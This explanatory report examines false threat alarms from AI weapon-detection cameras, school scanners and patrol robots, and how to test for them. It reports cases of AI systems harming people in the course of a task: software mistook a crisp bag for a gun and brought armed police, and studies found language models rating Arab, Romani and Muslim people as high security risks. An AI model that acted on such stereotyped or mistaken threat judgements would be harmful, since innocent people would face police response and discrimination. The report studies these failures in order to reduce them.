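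The county could test for this by comparing how often the software falsely flags Black and white students per hour in view, on the same cameras and in similar light. Raw alert counts would be misleading, because a school with more Black students will probably have more alerts about them even if the software treats everyone alike.

People can also add bias when they respond to an alert. Davis asks whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his teammates had been white, a question that examining the software could not answer. When WMAR-2 News asked Engel a similar question about the failures of communication, he replied, "Probably not."

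### Thousands of alerts and a lawsuit

Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of alerts since the district bought the software in 2023. According to The Banner, the inspector found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the stronger claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives.

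The two statements are not equivalent, because an alert about a police officer's own gun would be correct but need no response. The definition of a false alarm is also open to argument, since software that detects a water gun has arguably recognised the shape correctly. When a school board member asked in 2024 what the cameras had found, the superintendent offered a report on false alarms such as water guns, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County school board requests more school safety data* (2024).

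Alerts that bring the police can also be false. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, officers responded to an alert at Parkville High School, moved students and searched the building, but found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The share of alerts that involved a dangerous person with a gun could therefore be well below 1%. A 90% rating can't be the chance that a student is armed unless alerts with that rating are far more reliable than the rest.

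Engel says the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread over the 9,500 cameras in the inspector's report, that would be one per camera about every 790 days. A customer who tried the software on a single camera for a month would probably see no false alarms.

The four students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its school board, and several officials and police officers. Their claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. They want damages and a court order barring the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the district still uses the system in every school.

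In 2025 Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed". After the students sued, it apologised and said that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled". By both accounts, the failure came after the software had raised the alert. Eberhart (2026) explains in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* that the case raises the question of whether such a company is liable for false alarms. If a maker's responsibility ends once it has passed an alert to the customer, it has less financial reason to collect the footage that would prevent the next false alarm. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

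### Scanners at Baltimore City's schools

Baltimore City runs its schools separately from the county, and its high schools have walk-through scanners made by Evolv that check people and their bags for metal weapons. The scanners classify objects rather than behaviour, so they are further from a threat classifier than Omnilert's cameras are.

School officials told a city council committee that AI weapons scanners at 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is roughly 4,200 alerts a morning, nearly all caused by harmless things such as laptops and drinks cans. The scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school* attributes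 the 14,000 entries and the 30% alert rate to a pilot programme. At the same rate, the scanners would produce about 756,000 alerts over a 180-day school year.

Missing training examples probably don't explain so many false alarms, because anyone who designs a scanner for schools knows that pupils carry laptops. The scanners' sensitivity settings may matter more. The Maryland Center for School Safety says that detection depends on them, particularly for small knives, so a school that wants to find small knives may have to search more bags. Mark Conway, who chairs the committee, also said that the city doesn't use the system to tell one kind of weapon from another. The 30% rate therefore comes from one customer's scanners and settings, and other schools might get a different rate.

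City officials said that the lack of weapons suggests the scanners are a deterrent, and the county's superintendent made a similar case for Omnilert's cameras. Deterrence is possible, but the scanners would also find few weapons if few pupils had ever brought them or if the scanners missed them. Missed weapons are a real concern because the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv's scanners had failed to detect weapons in several schools, in a case that Evolv settled. To measure deterrence, the city would need to compare similar schools with and without scanners and count weapons by a method that doesn't rely on the scanners.

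A false alarm at a scanner usually leads to a bag search. This is a nuisance, and pupils may find it humiliating if it happens every morning, but staff can see within a minute that the object is a laptop. The county's false alarms are much rarer but can do far more harm, because they may bring police who expect a gunman.

### Ten false alarms a night

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose a patrol robot encounters 2,000 people a night and one person in 100,000 is a threat. The software labels 95% of threats correctly and gives a false threat label to only 0.5% of harmless people. These figures are invented. On an average night,

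true threat labels = 2,000 × (1/100,000) × 0.95 = 0.019

false threat labels ≈ 2,000 × 0.005 = 10

The robot therefore produces about ten false alarms a night and 0.019 true alerts, or one about every 50 nights. Only about 0.2% of the people it labels as threats are threats (0.019 / (0.019 + 10)). For half the alerts to be correct, the software could mislabel only about one harmless person in 105,000.

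A guard who finds that more than 99% of alerts are false therefore can't conclude that the software is bad or that its training data have gaps. The totals from Baltimore's schools don't support either conclusion, since armed pupils are presumably rare there too. To find a coverage problem, the customer has to check which harmless people the software mislabels.

Suppose the 0.5% applies only to people whose behaviour the training data cover. Suppose also that 5% of passers-by behave in ways the data leave out, and that the software labels 20% of them as threats.

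| Behaviour | Harmless people a night | Share with a false label | False labels a night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered | 1,900 | 0.5% | 9.5 |
| Not covered | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| All | 2,000 | about 1.5% | 29.5 |

The 5% account for 20 of the 29.5 false labels, or about two-thirds. A maker that tests only on familiar behaviour will report an error rate of 0.5%, and the customer will get about three times as many false alarms as that rate would produce.

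The best place to look for improvements is therefore the group that the training data doesn't cover. If new footage cut that group's error rate to 0.5%, the total number of false alarms would fall from 29.5 to 10. Halving the error rate for everyone else would only reduce the total to 24.75. Correcting the scores for the base rate or raising the threshold would also remove some alarms, but people whose scores are close to 1 because of extrapolation could be among the last to benefit.

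False labels are also spread very unevenly among individuals. A nurse who walks through the car park on 200 nights a year can expect about one false label in that time if the training data covers her behaviour, compared with an average of 40 for people in the uncovered group. Errors tend to repeat for the same person, so a nurse who uses a wheelchair might be falsely labelled on nearly every shift, while another member of the uncovered group never is.

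Better coverage doesn't solve the base-rate problem, however. Even with the gap closed, the robot gives about 500 false threat labels for every true one, so whoever receives the alerts has to assume that the next person flagged is almost certainly harmless.

### A pedestrian the design didn't provide for

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how automated-driving software can fail when someone behaves in a way its designers did not account for. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any marked crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

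The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unspecified "other" object. It switched between those two classes several times, changed to "bicycle", then changed again. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing.

The software used the changing labels to predict movement. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and treated an "other" object as stationary. Each time the label changed, it also stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, although they would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road.

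The software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

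The software failed to recognise Herzberg as a person in the path of a hazard, but it did not label her a threat. The crash is relevant to patrol robots because the same design flaw could produce false threat labels. For example, a patrol robot might record a man pushing a hospital trolley with a long metal drip stand on it. If the software switches between "person with trolley" and "person with pole" and discards his history each time, it loses the record of him leaving the ward and may classify him only by the pole.

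More footage of people with trolleys would help, as footage of people crossing away from marked crossings might have helped in Tempe. Engineers can also fix the tracking software so that it keeps a person's history when their label changes. This protects people whose behaviour is missing from the footage, because the software can follow a person's steady path even if it can't classify them.

### Humanoids that appear to attack people

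Two widely reported incidents of humanoid robots lunging at people offer no good evidence that the robots mistook harmless people for attackers, although videos of such lunges can give that impression.

In February 2025, an H1 humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree moved suddenly towards someone in the crowd at a festival in Tianjin. *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, says the person had held out a hand for a handshake. The AI-generated summary attributes the movement to a programming or sensor error and mentions no injury. It is weak evidence of the cause because it doesn't explain which program or sensor failed. It also doesn't indicate that the robot had software for judging people's intentions.

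The other incident took place in a Russian shop. According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, a customer pushed a humanoid robot, which staggered and paused. It then moved towards him, swinging its arms and legs, until staff and customers forced it to the floor. Some viewers described this as retaliation. Kiến Thức found no official explanation, no full information about the model or its operator, and no report of an injury.

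According to the site, the robot may have been trying to keep its balance. A humanoid measures its tilt and joint positions, then shifts its body, swings its arms or takes a step to bring its weight back over its feet. If the push disturbed its sensors, or the software calculated the wrong direction, the steps meant to steady it could have carried it towards the customer. A balance controller can do all this without detecting a person, and it would respond in much the same way if an object had hit the robot.

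Kiến Thức also explains why this kind of accident is hard to prevent. A robot that cuts power to its motors when hit may fall on someone nearby. If it keeps the motors running to recover its balance, it may keep moving forcefully. Engineers have to control its speed, force and distance from people. Adding more footage of friendly customers to its training data would not improve its balance.

To show that either robot had mistaken a person for a threat, investigators would need software logs that recorded a threat label or a high threat score for that person before the movement. The logs would also have to contain a rule connecting that label or score to the movement. Without such records, these incidents are better classed as hazards than as false threat labels.

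## Whether vision-language models judge unfamiliar people better

Vision-language models (VLMs) train on images and text about a huge range of subjects, so their training data probably includes far more pictures of crisp bags, sledges and drip stands than any robot dataset. An engineer can also question a VLM in ordinary words instead of collecting clips of threats. If gaps in training data cause false threat labels, VLMs might give fewer of them.

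Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, give a similar reason for trying vision-language models (VLMs) on robots. Ordinary deep-learning models perform worse on unseen objects, and researchers often recommend VLMs because they generalise, although evidence for this use is still limited. VLMs can also use context. A classifier that receives only skeletons may give a high threat score to a woman whose arm swings fast, while a VLM might recognise that the dog in front of her is waiting for a stick.

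But a VLM that recognises a wheelchair may still not have learned how wheelchair users normally behave in a car park. Its wide training data also includes stereotypes from what people have written and filmed about each other. A classifier trained on a robot dataset without any Romani people learns nothing about them, whereas a VLM may have been trained on thousands of sentences that call them thieves. New footage can fill a gap in the data, but it may not remove a stereotype the model has already learned. A VLM can also be confident when it is wrong, which matters more if its fluent explanation persuades a guard.

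### Context and harmless footage

The best results for these models come from films and online videos, not from robots. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) tested whether models could pick out clips that a security operator should look at. They used 799 clips from XD-Violence, 300 of them labelled normal. In one design, a VLM described every four seconds of video while other models noted objects, sounds and speech. A language model then read all the notes in time order and answered yes or no. This design scored 0.967 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A single model given the picture and sound directly scored 0.968.

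The team trained none of these models for the task. The violence classifiers that Coşkun and colleagues trained on one set of security footage were only 63% to 70% accurate on other sets. This comparison gives some support to the claim that broad training helps, but it is loose because the datasets and measures differ, and the large models' training data may include some of the same films.

The false alarm rate is less encouraging. On 151 further clips, which Mokhtari and colleagues used for development, the design with full notes had a precision of 0.936 and a recall of 0.957. Since 92 of the clips were violent, it must have flagged 88 of those and 6 of the 59 normal ones, or about 10%. At that rate, a robot that met 2,000 harmless people a night would raise about 200 false alarms. A robot in a car park might raise fewer, because ordinary film scenes include threatening stares and tense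 arguments.

A VLM would be more useful as a second check on people a classifier has already flagged. If the classifier gives ten false threat labels a night and the VLM confirms one in ten, only one remains. This assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since both may misjudge the same unusual-looking person. The VLM would also not help with people the classifier misses.

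Mokhtari and colleagues have clearer evidence that context prevents false alarms. In another of their designs, the language model searched the notes with tools instead of reading them all. It wrongly flagged 13 normal clips that the design with full notes got right. Eight of these errors happened because the search returned a false detection of a weapon, such as a pistol or a rocket launcher, without the descriptions around it. The full notes included descriptions that made each detection implausible. At Kenwood High School, such descriptions might have mentioned four teenagers waiting outside with a snack.

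More information didn't always help. When the team added a timeline and summaries of related events to the full notes, false alarms on the 59 normal development clips rose from 6 to 10 (counts again calculated from precision and recall). The summaries repeated what was already in the notes, so the extra alarms can't have come from new evidence.

An operator can also check the notes that such a system writes. The language model cited the notes behind each decision, and the team then hid those notes and ran the model again. The decision changed in 49% of cases, compared with 0.6% when they hid the same number of other notes at random. The citations were therefore usually relevant, but about half the time the system reached the same decision without them. An operator who found that a cited "pistol" was a phone could not assume that the alarm depended on that note.

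### Hazards seen from a robot

Farooq and colleagues tested three VLMs of similar size (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) on 34,912 frames recorded by real robots. The frames came from three collections: a robot moving among people indoors, another avoiding obstacles indoors, and a third in outdoor crowds. Each model had to classify the situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe from 2 to 32 recent images, either alone or with data on the robot's motion and nearby obstacles. Testing the three models with both kinds of input and 16 lengths of history made 96 configurations.

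The study tests the recognition of hazards, not of threatening people, because its correct labels came from distance and contact. In the first indoor collection, a frame was unsafe if the robot touched something or a pedestrian was closer than 0.6 metres, and safe if there was no contact or proximity signal and everyone was at least 1.2 metres away. Under these rules, a frame would be unsafe if a colleague leaned over the robot to read its serial number, but safe if the only person nearby was a man waving a knife five metres away.

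Qwen with images alone had the highest accuracy, 73.37%. But 71.6% of the frames were safe, so always answering "safe" would have been almost as accurate. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. Qwen did better on the potentially unsafe frames, finding 30.94% with 32 images and 50.43% when it also had the motion and obstacle data. With images alone, it classified 91.71% of the safe frames correctly, so it raised a needless warning on about one safe frame in twelve.

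These are poor results for models that must have trained on many pictures of people standing close together. But the test was harder than it sounds, because Farooq and colleagues left the distance limits out of the question and the models had to guess where "unsafe" began. They also suggest that blur and blocked views may have spoiled the images at the moment of contact. The models are small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. The study didn't include an ordinary classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether VLMs handle unfamiliar scenes better or worse than the software they would replace.

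Farooq and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's confidence and whether its answer was correct. For Qwen with images alone, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, so confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right. For InternVL with 26 to 32 images, it was between −0.47 and −0.52, so relying only on its most confident answers would have increased the share of mistakes. Qwen also had the best calibration of the three models, followed by LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL, though its stated confidence may still not have matched how often it was right.

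For a robot, a correct warning is useful only if it comes in time. Farooq and colleagues treated "potentially unsafe" as a warning and calculated how early it had to come:

time needed = reaction time + (speed / braking deceleration) + safety margin

A robot that travels at 1 metre per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and has a reaction time and margin of half a second each would need two seconds' warning to stop. The study counted a warning as actionable if it left the robot enough time to stop but came no more than a set interval earlier than necessary. It tried intervals of one to five seconds. With the five-second interval, this robot's warning would have to come between two and seven seconds before the event. The results below use that interval and cover 86 unsafe events.

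| Model and input | Too early | Actionable | Too late | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL, 2 images | 49 | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 51 | 18 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images with motion and obstacle data | 51 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

InternVL with six images gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but a model that warned constantly would have done so before all 86. This configuration classified only 54.29% of frames correctly. Even the best configuration gave an actionable warning in only 22% of events.

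The early warnings are a reason for caution, although the study doesn't measure false threat labels. A patrol robot that reacted to people this early would challenge many who would have done no harm.

### Learned stereotypes

A stereotype and a coverage gap can produce the same false threat label, but testing can distinguish them. If engineers change only a detail of the person's identity, such as nationality, and the threat score rises, the model associates that detail with danger. Adding more harmless footage of the same behaviour may not remove the association.

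Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, did this with two older text-only models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. The prompt described a security patrol officer who judges people as low, medium or high risk, and it ended just before the rating of a particular person. The team filled in descriptions such as "a deaf person" or "a British person" and calculated how probable each rating was as the next word.

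Mistral gave a "high" risk rating a probability of about 0.4 on average. The probability was at least 0.5 for people described as Black, Arab, Romani, Jewish or deaf, among others, and at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people. Mistral rated Japanese, British and European people as the least risky. GPT-3.5 gave "high" a probability near zero for almost everyone. The main exception was Iraqi people, at about 0.5.

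Another of their tasks separates stereotypes from missing data especially well. When GPT-3.5 was asked how clean a person's office would be, it predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" but not for a "Romani" person. Both words refer to the same people, so a lack of information about them can't explain the difference. The more likely cause is the contempt that many writers have attached to the word "Gypsy".

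The security task shows that the associations existed, but not how much they would affect a robot that could see the whole scene. The prompt asked the model to rate a person from identity alone, such as "Iraqi", and gave it no way to decline. Azeem and colleagues say the task is inherently problematic because identity doesn't cause a person to be a security risk.

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight newer VLMs photographs of 1,505 adults' faces and let them answer "cannot tell". The photographs came from a public collection with labels for gender, race and age. The sample included 855 men and 650 women, with 622 people labelled White, 353 Black, 276 Indian, 171 Asian and 83 "other". Nine multiple-choice questions concerned law and security, including whether the person was likely to pose a security threat, looked suspicious or seemed capable of violence. For eight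 of the nine, the only sound answer was "cannot tell", because a face provides no evidence. The ninth was about an object that could be mistaken for a weapon, and the sound answer was "no".

The models also answered open questions on the same subjects, and another language model checked those answers for bias based on appearance.

| Model | Sound answers on law and security | Open answers flagged as biased |
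| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | 2.5% |
| Ovis2.5 | 84.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.8% | 6.4% |
| InternVL3 | 79.3% | 9.5% |
| CogVLM | 68.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26.2% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 7.0% | 13.7% |

An answer of "no, this person is not a threat" counts as unsound, just as "yes" does, because a face can't establish either. Llama's 7.0% therefore doesn't mean that it called 93% of these people threats. Khazaie and colleagues don't report the threat question separately, so we can't calculate a rate of false threat labels from their results. They do show that several models readily judge people without grounds. Qwen3-VL gave far fewer sound answers than the older Qwen2.5-VL, so a newer version isn't necessarily safer.

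The evidence of unequal treatment is weaker. On the questions about law and security, the rate of unfavourable answers differed between groups by an average of 1.8 percentage points for gender, 2.1 for race and 1.2 for age. Khazaie and colleagues point out that a small gap in percentage points can still be a large ratio. On health questions, InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers about 0.9% of the time for Black faces and 0.1% for Asian faces, a ratio of nine to one. However, with 171 Asian faces and six questions, 0.1% is about one unfavourable answer. One more would have roughly halved the ratio, and the study reports no confidence intervals.

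The open answers about law and security don't show the pattern that Azeem and colleagues found in Mistral. The judge flagged 13.1% of answers about White people and 12.0% of those about Black people. It flagged more answers about men than women (13.5% and 11.4%), and more about people aged 60 or over than those under 30 (15.2% and 11.7%). But these figures are weak evidence of which groups a robot would treat unfairly. Some questions were about why an observer might mistakenly find the person threatening, and the judge could have flagged answers as prejudiced for describing other people's prejudice.

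A patrol robot normally sees a person's body, surroundings and some behaviour as well as the face, and this extra evidence could outweigh a stereotype. If the software sends a VLM only a flagged person's face and asks whether the person looks dangerous, the model loses that evidence and is in the same position as in FairLens. Sending the whole scene and accepting "cannot tell" as an answer would at least give the model relevant evidence and a way to decline.

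### How the question changes the answer

A VLM's output also depends on how the question defines a threat. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each question for a system that searches surveillance video for crimes. The easiest version for fighting is "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The second asks whether the frame shows something that "could be interpreted as" fighting, and the hardest asks whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that it shows fighting-like behaviour or its consequences. If a picture shows two brothers hugging roughly, a model could correctly answer "no" to the easiest version and "yes" to the second. The system treats any reply other than a clear yes or no as "unclear" and raises no alert. This is a simple way to let a model remain undecided, which a closed-set classifier cannot do.

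When Mokhtari and colleagues checked their notes by hand, they found that their definition of a threat greatly affected the count. Their language model labelled each line of speech that might be a threat, and the original definition included giving orders. The model marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. Limiting the definition to threats of violence reduced the number to 129, a drop of 82%, with the same model and footage.

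They don't report how many of the other 586 lines were harmless. The narrow definition could also miss a robber who orders someone to "give me your phone", because he hasn't mentioned violence. The broad definition covers him, but it also covers a father who orders his daughter to get down from a wall. To tell the two men apart, the software would need to know who is speaking to whom and how the other person reacts.

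Better training data can't fix a poor definition of a threat. If a customer tells a VLM to report anyone who is "loitering", the model may be following the instruction perfectly when it reports a nurse who has waited twenty minutes for her lift home. More footage of nurses would only help it recognise that she is loitering. The remedy is to ask about behaviour closer to harm, such as whether anyone is forcing a car door.

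An instruction meant to prevent false reports can backfire. Mokhtari and colleagues first told their VLM not to mention weapons, injuries, fire or vehicles unless they were visible. As a result, 91% of its descriptions ended by stating that there were none, sometimes just after describing a gun. With a neutral instruction, only 6% of descriptions contained any denial. A guard would have learned almost nothing from "no weapons visible" under the original wording, because the phrase appeared in nearly every description.

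## Testing for false threat labels before deployment

Changing a VLM's instructions, the threshold or the tracking software can change how many harmless people a robot labels as threats, so a team should test the complete software in the version it will deploy. The example here uses invented figures for a team preparing a patrol robot for the hospital car park.

### A test plan for the car park

The team first lists harmless behaviour. Nurses, porters and guards can describe what people do on site at two in the morning, and the team should ask them again in winter. For restricted areas, *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* lists harmless look-alikes such as maintenance staff, emergency responders and people waiting where they are allowed to. The team can also take each threat it wants the robot to recognise and ask which innocent act looks most like it. For example, a thief trying the doors of parked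 cars looks much like a visitor who has forgotten which car is hers.

Suppose the list has 40 kinds of behaviour. If the team splits its clips at random, people looking for keys, for example, will appear in both the training and the test data, and the test will measure only how well the classifier handles familiar behaviour. The team can instead sort the 40 kinds into five groups of eight and train the classifier five times, each time leaving out one group and testing on it. This tests every kind once on a classifier that wasn't trained on it, and the team can use the results to estimate how the classifier will treat behaviour that nobody thought to list.

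Similar kinds of behavior should be left out of the training data together. Leaving out "looking for keys beside a car" makes little difference if the data still show people tying their shoelaces beside cars. The method works less well for a vision-language model (VLM), because the team cannot remove anything from the maker's original training data.

Next, the team varies the light and visibility. With four kinds of light and three degrees of visibility (whole body, legs hidden, one arm hidden), 40 behaviours make 480 scenes. If that is too many, the team can film 160 scenes chosen to include every possible pair, such as each behaviour with each kind of light. It can then add the combinations of all three that worry it most, such as someone looking for keys at night with her legs hidden.

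Matched pairs show whether a particular detail causes false labels. The same person walks the same route and crouches at the same car, once with a hood up and once with it down. Suppose the team films 200 such pairs:

| Result | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| No label in either clip | 186 |
| Label in both | 3 |
| Label only with the hood up | 10 |
| Label only with the hood down | 1 |

The classifier labels 6.5% of the clips with the hood up as threats, and 2% of those with it down. Only the 11 pairs in which the two clips got different labels can show an effect of the hood, and in 10 of them the clip labeled a threat was the one with the hood up. If the hood made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The hood is therefore probably raising the scores.

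Nobody crouches the same way twice, so the team should also film some pairs with no deliberate change to see how much the scores vary. Software can produce more closely matched pairs than filming can. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* includes edited clips of ordinary walking that are a harder test than the benchmark's usual normal clips because they look more like the violent footage.

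The team also needs clips of real or acted threats to measure how many the robot misses. A robot that never labels anyone a threat produces no false threat labels, so the team must report missed threats alongside false labels, at the same threshold.

### Simulated people

Simulation lets a team test a robot against human behaviour that would be slow or dangerous to stage, such as stepping in front of it while it is moving. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used a vision language model (VLM) to invent such behaviour to test a warehouse robot made by PAL Robotics. The VLM receives a labelled map of a simulated warehouse, the robot's route and a requirement that it should try to make the robot violate, such as keeping a safe distance. It writes a scenario, assigns tasks to two simulated people and chooses the points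 they walk through. After each run, it receives the positions of the robot and the people and revises the people's routes, up to four times. It then writes a new scenario, using a record of the earlier ones to avoid repeating them.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran the same VLM without feedback or memory. In tests that tried to make the robot come too close to people, the robot hit people more often with the full method on all five routes. The average number of hits rose from 0.2 to 3.7 on the first route and from 0.7 to 8.0 on the third, but only from 1.2 to 1.3 on the fourth. However, the robot and the people moved in less varied ways with the full method on every route, perhaps because the search kept returning to the same few weaknesses.

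A patrol team could adapt the method by telling the VLM to raise a harmless person's threat score instead of causing a collision. This would show which innocent movements confuse the classifier, but not how often visitors make them, because the search looks for the worst cases. PAL's robot detects people by lidar, so their appearance hardly matters in the simulation. With a camera-based classifier, a high score might come from how the simulator draws a coat rather than from the person's movement.

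Other tools make simulated people easier to direct. *GROVE* (2026) turns a written description into pedestrian behaviour that runs in common robot simulators. *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (2026) includes people who run towards a robot, play with it or block its way. But someone still has to think of the behaviour or write the rules that produce it. *HARP-Bench* (2026), a test for robot arms, animates its people with movements recorded from human performers. It acknowledges that scripted events still miss much of the variety of real behaviour and how people and robots keep adjusting to each other. *HRIBench* (2026) reports a similar limit.

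### Volunteers and silent trials

Real people move more naturally, but volunteers differ from ordinary visitors. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway. Twenty of them already knew mobile robots, and the researchers expected the group to be biased in the robots' favour. The experiment compared a robot driving autonomously with one driven by remote control. In pilot tests, human operators had often slowed the robot down, so the researchers fixed its speed to make the two conditions comparable.

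Staged trials are most useful for people the robot would rarely meet otherwise. The team can invite 30 wheelchair users in a week instead of waiting months for them to pass. Volunteers should be people who have never seen the robot. Even so, they may move differently from people in real situations. For example, a volunteer asked to look for her keys may crouch more neatly than a tired nurse who has lost hers.

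In a silent trial, the robot patrols the real car park and runs its classifier but only logs the threat labels. Reviewers then check everyone the robot labelled, along with a random sample of the others, without seeing the scores. This is the only one of the three methods that tests the robot on the people who use the site. It doesn't cover other seasons or people's reactions to the robot's voice or siren. Reviewers also won't always be able to tell whether someone was a threat, for example when a man is pulling at a car door.

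Poor detection can make the results look better than they are, because a person the robot fails to detect can't receive a false label. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) reports a similar effect in camera software that decides whether a robot should stop for a nearby person. The software found only 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another, and these misses slightly reduced the rate of unnecessary stops. A patrol team should therefore count visitors independently, perhaps with a sensor at the entrance, and report the share that the robot detected.

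### Robots tested on changed human behaviour

Published tests of robots around people who behave in new ways mostly measure whether the robot reaches its goal or finishes its task. They don't measure threat labels, but their designs are useful.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained simulated robots to cross a square 12 metres wide with 20 people in it. They then changed the crowd without retraining the robots. In one test, 20% of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. In another, all the people followed a different mathematical model of walking, and in a third they walked in tight groups. Each result below comes from 1,250 test runs and is an average over three separately trained versions of the robot. A run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal in time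 without a collision.

| Method | Usual crowd | 20% rushing | New walking model | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% | 69.7% | 91.3% | 75.7% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% | 73.2% | 92.5% | 81.8% |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 96.9% | 87.2% | 99.0% | 94.1% |

The new method tracks the errors in its recent predictions of each person's path and gives more room to people whose paths it has predicted badly. It was the most successful method in every test, but rushing people still raised its collision rate from 2.9% to 12.8%. The top speed of 2 metres per second is high for this kind of research. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a robot that follows one person through a crowd, used top speeds of 0.7 to 1.4 metres per second for most simulated people.

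All three methods did better with the new walking model than with the one they had trained on, so unfamiliar behaviour isn't always harder. A team that tested only this change might conclude that its robot could handle anything new. CrowdNav++'s results in the group test also varied by more than 15 percentage points depending on the random numbers used in training, so a patrol team should test the exact model it will ship. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every possible change.

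In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that work at a table with a person, sorting waste or packing boxes. They trained the robots on recordings in which a person was always present, then ran 20 trials of each task under each condition. With a person in familiar clothes, their better model succeeded in an average of 75.8% of trials across six tasks. This fell to 65.0% when the person wore a new colour and to 64.2% with new people, whose builds differed from that of the person in the standard tests.

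Most of the extra failures were in handling objects. The robots usually still gave way to people, but they misread pointing gestures more often when a new person made them. This is relevant to a classifier that judges gestures, but it doesn't show that the classifier would mistake them for threats. For the clothing test, Song and colleagues had rotated clothing colours while collecting the training data, so they knew the test colours were absent from it rather than just rare.

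They also tested waste sorting with two people, a situation absent from the training data. The success rate stayed at 65%, and the robot avoided a collision in 44 of the 46 cases in which someone reached into its working area. With one person, it had avoided a collision in all 43 cases. If the two situations were equally risky, both collisions would fall in the two-person trials about 26% of the time by chance, so these trials don't show that two people are more dangerous. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which suggests testing simultaneous movement next. In the car park, that might be two friends reaching for the same dropped phone.

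### Counting people instead of frames

A team testing a patrol robot should count false threat labels by encounter. An encounter begins when a person comes into view and ends when that person leaves, however many frames it lasts. If the robot labels the person a threat at any point, the encounter counts as one false label.

Taiwo and Ekechi show why frames are a poor unit for counting errors. They used public videos of pedestrians filmed from above and imagined a stationary robot at each point of a grid on the ground. Each sample combined one pedestrian, one robot position and one frame. A sample was dangerous if the pedestrian was within half a metre of the robot, and the software made an error if it issued no stop command. In one scene, the most accurate method of locating people missed 56.7% of the 4,981 dangerous samples.

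If those samples were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. But successive frames show the same person in nearly the same place, so an error in one frame usually recurs in the next. Taiwo and Ekechi therefore divided the video into ten-second blocks and drew blocks at random, with repeats, 1,000 times, recalculating the error rate each time. This gave a range of 51.5% to 61.1%, about three and a half times as wide as it would be if the samples were independent. The 4,981 samples contained only about as much information as 400 independent ones.

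They also counted whole events, which ran from the moment a pedestrian came too close to the robot until the pedestrian moved away. The software missed 806 of 1,778 events, or 45%. This is lower than the rate for samples because one correct stop is enough to catch an event. For false threat labels, the error rate would be higher for events than for frames, because one wrong frame is enough to set off a siren. At ten frames a second, a robot whose classifier mislabels only one frame in 300 could confront everyone who stays in view for half a minute.

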